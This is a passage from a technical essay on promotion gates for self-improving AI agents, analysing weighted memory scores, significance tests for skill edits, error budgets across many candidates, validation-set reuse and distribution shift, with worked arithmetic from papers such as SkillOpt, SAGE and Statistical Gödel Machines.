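Here $r$ is relevance (how well the note matched the searches that found it), $f$ is frequency, $d$ is the diversity of queries, $t$ is recency, $m$ is recurrence over several days, and $c$ is conceptual richness, the density of concept tags that the software derives from the note's text and file path. The score, the number of recalls and the number of different queries must each reach a separate minimum.

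Take a note with signals of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, in that order. Its score is

$$0.270 + 0.216 + 0.090 + 0.150 + 0.050 + 0.030 = 0.806,$$

which would have passed at July's threshold of 0.8. If recency slips to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the score drops to 0.791 and the note fails. With a 14-day half-life, that slip takes a little over two days.

The new threshold greatly changes how long this note has to pass. At 0.8, its recency must be at least 0.96, which gives it about 20 hours. At 0.75, its recency needs to be only about 0.63, which gives it more than nine days. Lowering the threshold by 0.05 therefore makes the window roughly eleven times longer for this note. Real scores will differ a little because this example leaves out the small bonus OpenClaw adds for notes that came up in the earlier phases of dreaming.

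Trivial differences decide the outcome near the threshold. The note that scored 0.791 would reach 0.8 if its conceptual richness score rose from 0.5 to 0.65. Different wording could raise it that much without making the note any truer.

The larger weakness of a weighted score is that high scores on some signals can make up for a zero on another. If the threshold is $T$, a candidate with perfect scores on every other signal can pass with a zero on any signal whose weight is at most $1 - T$. At 0.8, that was true of every signal except relevance and frequency. At 0.75, it is also true of frequency, which has a weight of 0.24, so relevance is the only signal on which a zero guarantees rejection.

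A less extreme case is more worrying. Suppose a note comes up repeatedly on a single day in answer to several different queries. It has relevance of 0.9, full marks for frequency and recency, diversity of 0.6, richness of 0.5 and zero for recurrence over several days. Its total score is 0.78. July's gate would have rejected the note, but today's gate accepts it, even though a lesson learned during a single afternoon's outage would have this profile.

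Separate minimums prevent this, but only for the properties that have one. OpenClaw sets minimums for recalls and queries, so a high relevance score can't make up for a lack of recalls. It sets none for recurrence over several days, which contributes at most 0.10 to the score. Requiring recalls on at least two different days would block the note from the bad afternoon, however high it scored on other signals.

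Averages hide weakness in the same way. The instincts rule requires an average confidence of 0.8 across projects, and the highest score any instinct can have is 0.9. With two projects, neither can be below 0.7. With six, five scores of 0.9 can carry one of 0.3, the lowest possible:

$$\frac{5 \times 0.9 + 0.3}{6} = 0.8.$$

That low score may come from the one project where extending the habit would do harm, because the developer there kept correcting it. A second condition, such as requiring every project to score at least 0.5, would catch the conflict. The rule also matches instincts by ID, so two projects that store the same lesson under different IDs don't count as agreeing.

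Setting a minimum for every signal would reject many good candidates. If OpenClaw did this for its six signals, and a good candidate had a 90% chance of meeting each minimum independently, only about 53% of good candidates would pass ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$). With a combined score, a candidate can still pass despite one unlucky measurement. The score also ranks candidates, which OpenClaw needs because its memory file has a size limit. It is reasonable to set minimums only for the few properties a candidate must have, and to rank the remaining candidates by score.

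### Criteria that overlap

One criterion in a gate can make another redundant. OpenClaw's current defaults require three recalls and three different queries. If each query counts as a recall, as the names suggest, any note found by three different queries already has at least three recalls, so the recall minimum never rules out any additional notes. It did have an effect in April's core mode, which required three recalls but only two different queries.

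The score also overlaps with these minimums. Frequency, diversity and recurrence over several days make up 49% of its weight, and all three tend to rise when the agent looks a note up more often. A note may therefore do well on nearly half the score only because the agent looks it up often.

SOMA's automatic route has a similar problem. *Promotion Pipeline* gives the increments behind its confidence score as 0.15 per agent and 0.02 per trace, a trace being the record of one run. If these simply add, a pattern with $a$ agents and $n$ traces has

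$$\text{confidence} = 0.15\,a + 0.02\,n.$$

Five agents and eight traces give $0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91$, which passes the confidence test. Five agents have at least five traces between them, so the pattern needs only three more than the minimum. Six agents give 0.90 without counting any traces, which is also enough to pass. Among candidates that meet the five-agent requirement, the confidence test can therefore reject only those with exactly five agents and fewer than eight traces.

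Two agents with 30 traces also reach a score of 0.90, and SOMA's guide for reviewers describes any score of 0.8 or more as a strong cross-agent pattern. Without the separate minimum of five agents, that pair could set policy for the whole organization.

This reading depends on simple addition, and SOMA's own sample list doesn't fit it:

| Sample proposal | Agents | Traces | Confidence shown | Confidence by addition |
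|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry-heavy agents | 6 | 14 | 0.82 | 1.18, above the top of the scale |
| Fetch-data dominance | 4 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Payload size limit | 1 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Stale cache pattern | 2 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The third row also exceeds the cap of 0.5 for a single agent. The listed values may be illustrative rather than calculated, or the software may use some other formula. The first proposal easily qualifies for automatic promotion if its confidence is calculated by addition, but the confidence shown is below 0.9, which would leave it waiting for a person. An operator can't tell from the documentation which would happen, and should run a few known cases through the software before turning on automatic promotion.

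A better second criterion for SOMA would measure something that the agent count doesn't, such as whether runs that followed the pattern succeeded more often than those that didn't, or whether the agents involved run on different code. Builders can check any gate for overlapping criteria by counting, for each criterion, the past candidates that it alone rejected. If the count is zero, the criterion added no protection on those candidates.

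### Rejecting a candidate or waiting for more evidence

For most of these criteria, failure means only that the evidence is insufficient so far. A candidate with two occurrences may have three next week, so a candidate that fails a count should normally wait. In SOMA's automatic route, for example, proposals below either threshold stay in the queue for a person to review.

A human rejection in SOMA is final, however. Nobody can promote the rejected entry later, and the software won't propose the same pattern again if the evidence overlaps. In the documentation's example, a reviewer rejects a pattern because only two agents have shown it and it needs "broader validation". That rejection may stop the software from proposing the pattern again even after broader validation, so the reviewer would do better to leave the entry pending. Gates should record insufficient evidence separately from a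 judgement that the candidate is harmful, because new evidence should reopen the first but not automatically the second.

### Evidence for the thresholds

The four projects' documentation describes how their gates are designed but doesn't show that the thresholds separate good candidates from bad ones. None of it reports a rate of false promotions or missed improvements.

OpenClaw gives the fullest reasoning. Its designers keep scoring, thresholds and eligibility in ordinary code and let the language model exercise judgement only inside those limits. For instance, after a note passes the gate, a model decides whether to add it to the memory file or merge it with an existing entry, and the software rejects a rewrite that would delete too much. The OpenClaw architecture page also cites research on agent memory that supports choosing carefully what to write down, reflecting on past events with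 references to the evidence, and processing material between sessions. This research doesn't help decide whether the minimum score should be 0.75 or 0.8, or whether the minimum number of recalls should be three or five. The word "calibrated" in the release notes suggests that somebody compared alternatives, but the notes give no data or method.

SOMA sets its confidence threshold at 0.9 so that only strong patterns qualify, but that reason just restates the threshold. More usefully, it advises operators to turn on automatic promotion only after they have reviewed early proposals and found that they trust the scores, and preferably with ten or more agents. The instincts project doesn't justify its thresholds of two projects and 0.8, though *Continuous Learning v2*, another guide to the same add-on, gives the same numbers.

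Popoto, a software library with memory functions for agents, has published tests of this kind. Its developers varied its constants in pairs and measured how well the system then ranked what it retrieved. *Tuning Magic Numbers* reports no interaction between the threshold that decides what gets written to memory and the starting weight paired with it. It also reports on a constant that sets how much acting on a memory strengthens it. Below 1.0, the ranking score dropped sharply to 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect, whatever the value of the paired constant. Above 1.0, neither constant affected the score. One of the test scenarios has just 13 facts, and good ranking doesn't prove that an agent will act well. Still, builders can use a sweep like this to see which numbers deserve attention, and the four gates have nothing comparable.

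OpenClaw's July documentation described the nearest thing to a direct test of a candidate, called a "shadow trial". The trial compares an agent's answer to a prompt without access to the candidate memory with an answer given with access, and a report recommends promoting, deferring or rejecting the candidate. These trials only produced reports, which could affect the order of candidates or the notes for reviewers but could not promote anything. OpenClaw's quality-assurance suite included a scenario for the trials, but this did not put them into production. The current page on dreaming no longer describes them.

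## Setting the threshold for a measured improvement

A gate can also test a candidate directly by running the system with and without it on a validation set and comparing the scores. Someone then has to decide how large the gain must be, and usually any gain is enough.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies that rule to a single skill document, used by an agent whose model never changes. The agent works through a batch of training tasks, and a second model, the optimizer, reads the records and proposes a few additions, deletions and replacements. The agent then attempts a separate set of validation tasks with the edited document. The edit stays only if the average score is strictly higher than the current document's. The optimizer also gets a list of recently rejected edits so that it doesn't keep proposing them. The final score comes from a third set of tasks that isn't used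 to propose or accept edits.

Yang and colleagues compared the method with hand-written skills, skills that a model wrote in one go, and rival optimizers, in 52 combinations of model, benchmark and surrounding software. The method came first or tied for first in all of them. With GPT-5.5 in ordinary chat, it raised the average score over six benchmarks from 58.8 without a skill to 82.3. The gate rejected most proposals, accepting only one to four edits in each of six runs that the researchers examined. Scores on the validation tasks also tracked scores on the final test. It is hard to say how much the gate contributed to these results, because the main component tests switch off the limit on edits, the list of rejected edits and a slower round of revision, but not the gate.

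### Hidden regressions and lucky winners

The rule's first fault is that it compares only averages, which hide regressions. Suppose the current version solves 30 of 50 validation tasks and an edited version solves 32. The edit may have fixed two tasks and broken none, or fixed ten and broken eight. The rule treats these edits alike, though the second would annoy anyone who relied on the eight broken tasks. The gate's records often already contain the per-task results needed to tell them apart. For example, *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a comparison of five ways to revise skills, ran SkillOpt's current and edited documents on the same validation cases, but the acceptance rule used only the two mean scores.

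The other fault is that the rule rewards luck. A model's answers vary from run to run, and 50 tasks are a small sample. Suppose a system's true success rate on such tasks is 50%, and it currently scores 25 out of 50. An edit that makes no real difference has a 44% chance of scoring higher. If the optimizer offers ten such edits, the best will score about 30 on average, which looks like a gain of ten percentage points even though the system has not improved. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high because luck helped make it the highest.

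*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often the any-gain rule accepts edits that scored higher only by luck. Small Qwen2.5 models solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed one edit to their instructions in each round. The gate tested each edit on 40 problems, and a separate audit used 120 new ones to check whether each accepted edit had really helped.

In one experiment the author planted a harmful instruction, and deleting it was the one large improvement available. Under the any-gain rule, 30% to 42% of accepted edits brought no gain in the audit, depending on the model. In the other experiment no large improvement was available, and the models answered with some randomness, as deployed agents do. There the rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, 72% to 100% of them false promotions, and the weakest model ended 4.9 points worse than it started.

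The models are tiny, with three to five runs per setting, and an audit of 120 problems will mislabel some small gains, but the contrast with SkillOpt's one to four accepted edits is still useful. SkillOpt's agents had a lot to learn about spreadsheets and office documents, and one accepted edit accompanied a rise of 29.3 points on a mathematics benchmark. The any-gain rule does little harm when real gains are that large, but once the easy gains are gone, most of the changes it accepts may be noise.

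### A paired test, step by step

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, kept SkillOpt's optimizer and replaced its gate. The new gate works as follows.

1. It runs the current skill and the edited skill on the same validation tasks and marks each result right or wrong.
2. It counts the wins, $w$, which are tasks that only the edited skill solves, and the regressions, $\ell$, which are tasks that only the current skill solves. Tasks on which the two agree drop out, since they don't help to tell the skills apart.
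3. It computes a discounted gain, $\Delta_\lambda = w - \lambda \ell$. The penalty $\lambda$ is at least 1, and setting it to 2 means that one broken task cancels two repaired ones.
4. It computes the share of previously solved tasks that the edit broke, $\rho = \ell / n_S$, where $n_S$ is the number the current skill solved.
5. It calculates how easily luck could have produced the wins.

For the last step, consider an edit that exactly breaks even once the penalty applies. Among the tasks it changes, the share of wins must be $q_\lambda = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is one half for $\lambda = 1$ and two thirds for $\lambda = 2$. The gate asks how often such an edit would win at least $w$ of the $w + \ell$ changed tasks:

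$$p = \Pr\left[\text{Bin}(w+\ell,\; q_\lambda) \ge w\right].$$

Here Bin is the number of successes in $w + \ell$ independent trials, each with probability $q_\lambda$. The gate promotes the edit only if $\Delta_\lambda > 0$, $p < \alpha$ and $\rho \le \tau$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of a false positive and $\tau$ caps the regressions. Otherwise it keeps the current skill.

With $\lambda = 1$, five wins and three regressions give

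$$p = \frac{56 + 28 + 8 + 1}{2^8} = \frac{93}{256} \approx 0.36.$$

An edit with no real merit would match or beat this result more than a third of the time. Eight wins and no regressions give a probability of $1/256 \approx 0.004$, which is convincing. If $\lambda$ rises to 2, the same record gives $(2/3)^8 \approx 0.039$, which only narrowly passes at the conventional $\alpha$ of 0.05.

Anyone who implements the formula should check the inequality sign, because at least one copy of the paper has a strict "greater than $w$". Wang and colleagues can't intend this, because they state that $p$ equals 1 when no task changes, and a strict sign would make it 0. It would also make $p$ zero for any edit without regressions, so an edit with a single lucky win would pass at every level of $\alpha$.

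The penalty is expensive in evidence. These are the fewest wins that pass at $\alpha = 0.05$:

| Regressions | Wins needed, $\lambda = 1$ | Wins needed, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 |

The positive-gain condition is redundant at any sensible setting. If $\Delta_\lambda$ is zero or negative, $p$ is at least one half, so the significance test already rejects the edit for any $\alpha$ up to 0.5. The regression cap, however, can reject edits that pass the test. With $\lambda = 1$, an edit with 40 wins and ten regressions easily passes. But if the current skill solved only 50 tasks, the edit has broken a fifth of them, and a cap of 10% would reject it.

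Pairing the results does not by itself change the gate's decisions, because $w - \ell$ is positive exactly when the average rises. With $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\tau$ all set to 1, the gate reduces to SkillOpt's rule. Its decisions can differ from that rule's when the designer weights regressions more heavily than wins, caps the number of regressions, or requires wins to outnumber regressions by more than chance would explain.

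### How the paired gate performed

Wang and colleagues compared the two gates on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, spreadsheets, search questions, office documents and simulated housework. They used four models (DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6) and gave both gates the same number of proposed edits and the same token budget.

Under SkillOpt's rule, the regression rate (the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit broke) ranged from 2.4% to 45.6% and was highest on office documents and mathematics. The new gate lowered the rate in 19 of the 20 settings, to zero in 13 of them, and left it unchanged in the other. The researchers' definition suggests that they counted regressions on the validation tasks. If so, the result is weaker than it looks, because the gate rejects edits for breaking those same tasks.

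Final scores, which are better evidence, rose in all 20 settings, by 8.73 points on average. With DeepSeek, the mathematics score rose from 34.15 to 48.78 and the office score from 32.93 to 45.12. A version with the paired criterion but no significance test gained 6.20 points, so the test added only 2.53. A builder who finds the binomial formula too difficult could get most of the benefit by counting broken tasks and giving them an extra penalty.

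A stricter gate can end with a better skill even though SkillOpt's gate, given the same current version, would accept every edit the stricter one accepts. Once SkillOpt's gate accepts an edit that the stricter gate rejects, the two runs hold different documents, and the optimizer proposes different edits to each. If the accepted edit breaks eight tasks, later edits have to repair the damage, and they may not be able to.

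Gains may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers tuned $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\tau$ on held-out data, whereas SkillOpt's rule has nothing to tune. They don't report the values they chose, the sizes of the validation sets or any repeated runs, so nobody can tell how much a score would vary between runs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a consistent lead across 20 settings, but the 8.73 figure could easily be several points off.

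This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that validation scores track test scores, because a skill can raise the average score on both sets while breaking old tasks in both.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The gate requires a checker that marks each task right or wrong, so it can't handle graded answers without a different statistic. It counts wins and regressions without regard to size, so it may miss a small but consistent improvement. The guarantee covers one comparison at a time and weakens as the gate reuses the same validation tasks across edits.

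### The price of a small validation set

A strict gate misses small improvements unless it is run on many tasks. Suppose an edit would fix 10% of all tasks and break 5%, a real gain of five points. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a paired gate needs about 400 validation tasks to have an 80% chance of accepting it. An edit that fixes 25% and breaks 5% needs only about 50. ZayxShawn found the same pattern. When the planted improvement was large, a paired test of fixed size accepted that one edit and no other. With a milder handicap, worth about 18 points, ZayxShawn's own gate, a paired test that can stop early, gained 14 of those points on average. The any-gain rule gained all 18, but 17% of its promotions were errors.

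Many builders can't run 400 tasks, particularly when each one requires a long session with several agents. Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) faced this problem in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, where teams of agents rewrite their own skills and reorganize the team. The gates use 20 validation problems and an $\alpha$ of 0.3.

For a new skill, the gate uses the current version's stored score as the reference. A candidate passes if it solves more problems than the reference and if a system with the reference success rate would score at least as high no more than 30% of the time. If the reference is 10 out of 20, the pass mark is 12. A candidate whose true success rate is still 50% would pass about 25% of the time.

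Hwang and colleagues chose the loose level because rerunning an unchanged team altered the outcome of about a third of the problems, and they judged that a strict level would reject almost every candidate. The arithmetic supports this judgment. A third of 20 problems is about seven changed outcomes, and a candidate would pass a paired test at $\alpha = 0.05$ only if all seven were wins.

The same paper uses the opposite rule for changes to the team, such as adding a role or rewriting shared instructions. The current and revised teams both attempt the 20 problems, and the gate reverts the change only if the revised team does clearly worse. If the current team solves ten, for example, the change is reverted only if the revised team solves eight or fewer. The table gives the chance that a change survives each rule, assuming the reference score of ten is accurate and the problems are independent.

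| True success rate after the change | Accept clear gains (12 or more) | Revert clear losses (keeps 9 or more) | Accept at $\alpha = 0.05$ (15 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6% | 40% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 94% | 13% |
| 70% | 89% | 99% | 42% |

The two rules use the same $\alpha$, but the first rejects a change unless the evidence favours it, while the second keeps a change unless the evidence counts against it. Under the second rule, a change that cuts the success rate from 50% to 40% survives two times in five. Hwang and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that the team made these decisions itself, under the social arrangement they were studying, so the gate should block only clear harm. That makes sense for an experiment on how teams organize themselves, but as a general promotion gate the rule lets useless changes pile up. Before the researchers limited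 the number of changes per round, some teams of six roles had grown to as many as 17. The rule suits changes that somebody wants for another reason, such as a security fix or a shorter instruction file, where the only worry is that performance might suffer.

Two details of these gates waste evidence, which is already scarce with only 20 problems. Although both teams attempt the same problems, the test compares only their totals, so a team that solves five problems the other failed and fails five the other solved looks unchanged. And once the gate accepts a skill, its score becomes the next reference, so a lucky score makes a real improvement harder to accept. If a skill with a true success rate of one half passes with 12, the next candidate needs 14. A candidate with a true rate of 60% would have reached the original threshold of 12 about 60% of the time, but it reaches 14 only 25% of the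 time. Running the current version again alongside each candidate avoids this problem but takes 20 more sessions.

### Requiring agreement among several evaluators

An average can hide a loss for one user of a skill as well as for one task. Organizations often share a skill among agents built on different models, and an edit that helps one model may confuse another. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiEvoSkill*, therefore have several models, which they call jurors, run both the current skill and the candidate. Each juror works on a fixed share of the validation tasks, and the gate computes the change in each juror's score. On three planning benchmarks, a candidate must meet all of these criteria:

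- No juror's score falls by more than 0.03.
- The mean change is at least 0.01.
- At least half of the jurors do no worse than before.

The gate also checks the skill's structure, which the system stores as a graph of steps, and has language models look for missing or contradictory dependencies between steps. Each of the score criteria can reject an edit that the other two would pass, as three invented edits with four jurors show:

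| Changes in the four jurors' scores | Worst | Mean | Share not worse | Criterion that rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.12, +0.02, +0.01, −0.08 | −0.08 | +0.0175 | 75% | Worst juror |
| +0.01, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | +0.0025 | 100% | Mean |
| +0.12, −0.02, −0.02, −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.015 | 25% | Share not worse |

The worst-juror limit protects the model that an edit would hurt most. The mean requirement rejects edits that have almost no effect, and the share requirement prevents an edit from being approved because of one juror's high score when it slightly harms all the others.

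None of the three accounts for sample size, and the worst-juror limit is especially sensitive to it. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low, so the limit will reject more good edits if jurors are added without adding tasks. Du and colleagues allow a drop of 0.10 on the spreadsheet benchmark, which has 40 validation tasks marked right or wrong. If four jurors had ten tasks each, a drop of 0.10 would be one task.

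Du and colleagues tested the criteria by removing them one at a time. On the benchmark of how-to instructions, the final score fell from 55.58 to 42.32 without the worst-juror limit, to 41.23 without the mean and to 40.84 without the share. On a tool-use benchmark, it fell from 53.88 to between 45.40 and 47.06, but that benchmark has only 18 tasks, so the drops amount to about one and a half tasks at most. All the results come from one random seed.

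A comparison in the same paper is another reason to interpret the drops cautiously. SkillOpt, whose gate checks only the average score, scored 53.54 on the tool-use tasks, well above every version of the new system with one score criterion removed and only 0.34 points below the full system. The full system led SkillOpt by more on spreadsheets, 86.07 to 82.14 on 280 test tasks, but it also uses several models to propose edits, so that gain can't all be attributed to the gate.

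## Keeping fixed thresholds valid as the system changes

All of these tests compare one candidate with one current version. A gate in daily use evaluates hundreds of candidates, often on the same tasks, while the agent, its users and the underlying model all change. A threshold that was sound at first may mean something quite different by the hundredth candidate, even if its value stays the same.

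### Many candidates, one error rate

Suppose a test has a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that makes no difference. If an agent proposes 100 such candidates and the tests are independent, the gate accepts five of them on average. The chance that it accepts at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994.$$

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the 100 tests, so that each is run at the 0.05% level. The chance of any false promotion in the whole series then stays at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. However, each candidate needs more evidence to pass. In a one-sided paired test at the 5% level, a candidate with no regressions passes with five wins ($1/2^5 \approx 0.031$). At the 0.05% level, it needs 11 ($1/2^{11} \approx 0.00049$). The edit that fixes 10% of tasks and breaks 5%, which needed about 400 validation tasks for an 80% chance of acceptance,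 now needs more than 1,000.

Checking a single candidate's results as they arrive, and stopping as soon as the test passes, causes the same problem on a smaller scale. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of the current stake on the candidate at every validation task. With a fraction of one half, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5, a regression halves it and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Being able to stop at any moment raises the number of straight wins needed from five to eight.

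### An error budget for the whole run

Wu and colleagues use such tests to replace the proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with statistical evidence. The operator chooses a total budget $B$, the highest acceptable chance of even one false promotion over the system's life. Before the $k$-th test, the gate sets aside a share $\alpha_k$, and the shares may never add up to more than $B$. Failed and interrupted tests use up their shares too, and a restart must not reset the counter. If each test has at most an $\alpha_k$ chance of accepting a worthless candidate, given everything that happened before it, then adding up the shares shows that the chance of any false promotion is at most $B$.

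Equal division works only if someone knows how many tests there will be. The schedule $\alpha_k = B/[k(k+1)]$ has no end, because its shares ($B/2$, $B/6$, $B/12$ and so on) never total more than $B$. A third option, for a known number of tests, makes the shares shrink in proportion to $1/k$. With a budget of 5%, a candidate without regressions needs this many wins:

| Test number | Equal shares of 100 tests | Shares shrinking as $1/k$, 100 tests | $B/[k(k+1)]$, no fixed end |
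|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 100 | 11 | 14 | 18 |
| 1,000 | Budget spent | Budget spent | 25 |

The requirement grows slowly, but eventually no candidate can meet it on a small validation set. With 20 tasks and the open-ended schedule, no candidate can pass from the 229th test onwards, even one that solves all 20 tasks when the current version solves none. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if there is a fixed limit to how strongly any one test can favour a candidate, the expected number of promotions over an endless run is finite. To keep improving, the system needs larger tests over time.

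The experiments give mixed support for using the budgeted gate. In one, a program for approximating integrals could change how finely it divided each interval, and the researchers simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. A gate that accepted anything that looked better on eight sampled tasks made at least one false promotion in 76.5% of runs. The budgeted gate made none and finished with a slightly better program (77.66% of tasks solved, against 75.82%), but it used nearly nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each candidate also made no false promotions, used fewer evaluations than the budgeted gate and finished with a program that solved 77.68% of tasks.

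In four synthetic settings, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs had a false promotion under the ordinary test, compared with 0.20% or less under the error budget. Final performance was lower with the budget in all four settings because it also led the gate to reject useful changes. Almost all the false promotions it prevented were changes with no effect, which do little damage. An error budget therefore makes most sense for changes whose failure would do serious damage, such as edits to payment handling. For notes about email greetings, a 5% test for each candidate is probably enough.

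### Reused validation tasks

The budget depends on each test being valid given the results of earlier tests. Reusing the same validation tasks violates this condition, because those results have already shaped the candidate.

Suppose someone who knows none of the answers to a quiz of 100 yes-or-no questions can submit 100 sheets of random guesses and see the score of each. They keep the sheets that score above half, reverse every answer on those that score below half, and then answer each question by majority vote across the sheets. Their final sheet gets about 79 of the 100 questions right, but they would still get only about half of any new questions right. An optimizer that keeps the edits that scored well and drops the others inflates its score in the same way, though less, even if no one intends to cheat.

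Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed one remedy, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). A holdout is data kept back for testing. An analyst can use the training data freely and ask any question about the holdout, but sees only estimates that use random noise to hide the influence of any single example. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, returns the training average when it closely matches the holdout average, and a noisy holdout average otherwise. This method suits large datasets. In a validation set of 50 tasks, each task is worth two percentage points, so noise strong enough to hide one task's influence would also hide many real gains.

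*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its method reveals a score only when an entry beats the team's previous best by a set step, and then rounds it. Suppose a team's best recorded error rate is 40% and the step is five points. If its next entry has an error rate of 37%, the team sees 40% again and learns only that the entry didn't clear the step. An entry at 34% sets a new record, shown as 35%.

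The Ladder works because the record can improve only about $1/\text{step}$ times, so the replies reveal little about the hidden answers, however many entries a team submits. Blum and Hardt prove that with $k$ entries and $n$ test examples, the leaderboard's error grows no faster than $(\log(k)/n)^{1/3}$. Under the usual method on the competition site Kaggle, it can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. Other researchers had shown that no efficient method can accurately score an unlimited number of entries chosen in response to earlier scores. That result doesn't apply to the Ladder because it tracks only the best entry so far, which is also the only information a gate needs.

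The guarantee is of little direct use at the scale of agent testing. Blum and Hardt's formula requires about 40,000 examples to reach 95% confidence for 100 entries, a step of 0.05 and a further 0.05 of sampling error. That is a worst-case figure, and the method did better in practice. A deliberate attack produced only a small bias, and the method's rankings of a real competition's entries did not differ significantly from Kaggle's. Even without the guarantee, builders can easily apply the principle by giving the optimizer only a pass or fail result for each candidate.

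Sharing a validation set among several agents weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Ten agents that pool what they learn but keep separate versions and records resemble one participant with ten accounts.

The most direct solution is to draw new tasks for each candidate. Wu and colleagues did this with an image classifier, freezing each candidate before drawing 25,000 images at random from a pool of 49,968. The first candidate gained 11.9 points and passed. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but it had 401 wins and 405 regressions on the fresh draw, so the gate kept the current version. The same image can appear in both draws, which is acceptable because the test measures accuracy on the pool. However, if whatever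 proposes the candidates receives details of the results, later candidates can still gradually fit the pool at the expense of tasks outside it.

### A bar set by the best score so far

Some gates keep the rule fixed but let the pass mark rise. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts a new set of skills only if its validation score beats the best score so far, starting from the agent's score without skills. As the previous section showed, a stored score can make the next comparison harder. The effect is worse over a long run because the pass mark is the highest of all the noisy scores so far.

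Suppose the current version solves each of 50 validation tasks half the time. A candidate that is no better has about a 3% chance of scoring 32 or more, so after 20 such candidates there is about a 48% chance that at least one has raised the pass mark to 32 or higher. A candidate that solves 60% of tasks on average would have a 90% chance of beating the fair reference score of 25, but only a 24% chance of beating 32. Operators would think the system had stopped finding improvements, even though the gate was rejecting them.

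Tang and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. Their method still beat three rival ways of developing skills, and it raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score across five benchmarks by 23.9 points. The proposer also reads a log of every earlier proposal, including rejected ones, with its exact validation score. The log helps the proposer avoid repeating mistakes, but it also provides the kind of feedback that the Ladder withholds.

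Rerunning the current version alongside each candidate avoids comparison with a lucky past score, but a gate that tolerates small losses then allows the kind of slow decline that Shao and colleagues found in self-training. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), whose work on medical software Wu and colleagues cite, call this bio-creep. The remedy is again to compare each candidate with a fixed early version too.

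### When tasks, models and stakes change

Whether a threshold works also depends on how many tasks the system handles. The rule that promotes a lesson after three occurrences in 30 days is an example. If a misleading coincidence turns up once in 1,000 tasks and one agent handles ten tasks a day, the chance of at least three occurrences in 30 days is about 0.4%, so reaching the threshold is decent evidence for the lesson. If 200 such agents pool their records, the same coincidence turns up about 60 times in 30 days, and three occurrences are no longer useful evidence.

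A better model can also make a test useless by reaching the maximum score. On a benchmark of simulated housework, Gemini 3.5 Flash already scored 100% on WikiSkill's validation tasks, so no candidate could score higher. Its score on the separate test tasks was 85.9%, the same as without skills. The agent still had room to improve, but the validation tasks could no longer detect any improvement.

Changes in what users ask for can also cancel out gains that a gate has correctly certified. Cai and colleagues quantify this in their September 2026 theory of reliable changes to an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a fixed model. They measure the shift between two periods as the smallest share of tasks that must be replaced to turn the first mix into the second, and subtract the total of these shifts from the total guaranteed gain. For example, ten promotions that each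 guarantee one point guarantee ten in total, but if the mix shifts by 2% at each step, the deduction is 20 points and no gain is guaranteed. Performance may well have improved anyway, since the calculation assumes the worst about every replaced task, but the old tests no longer prove it.

The harm an error causes can change even if its probability stays the same. A 5% chance of promoting a useless change may be acceptable for an agent that drafts reports. If the operator later lets the agent issue refunds, the chance is still 5%, but each mistake now costs money.

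### The two-gate rule

Cai and colleagues also ask what a gate must measure before it can guarantee an overall improvement. They divide the agent's work into tasks it currently fails and tasks it currently handles. A task that it sometimes fails counts partly towards each group. Three quantities matter:

- $Z$ is the current failure rate.
- $L$ is the improvement on failed tasks, as a share of all tasks. If the agent fails 20% of tasks and a candidate repairs half of those, $L$ is 0.10.
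- $D$ is the average size of the change on tasks the agent already handles, with gains and losses both counted as positive.

In the worst case every change on a handled task is a loss, so the overall gain is at least $L - (1-Z)D$. The gate has only estimates of these quantities, which the formulas below mark with hats. The two-gate rule promotes a candidate if

$$\hat{L} \ge \tau, \qquad \hat{D} \le \delta,$$

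and the two thresholds leave a positive margin after allowing for estimation error:

$$\Delta = \tau - \varepsilon_L - (1-\hat{Z}+\varepsilon_Z)(\delta+\varepsilon_D) > 0.$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the gate allows for in the corresponding estimate. Under the theory's sampling conditions, the chance that the gate promotes a candidate whose true gain is below $\Delta$ is at most a chosen $\beta$. These chances add up across rounds, as in an error budget.

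$\beta$ limits how often a round ends in a bad promotion, but the share of promotions that are bad can be much higher. If $\beta$ is 1% and the gate promotes something in only 2% of rounds, up to half of its promotions could be bad without breaking the guarantee.

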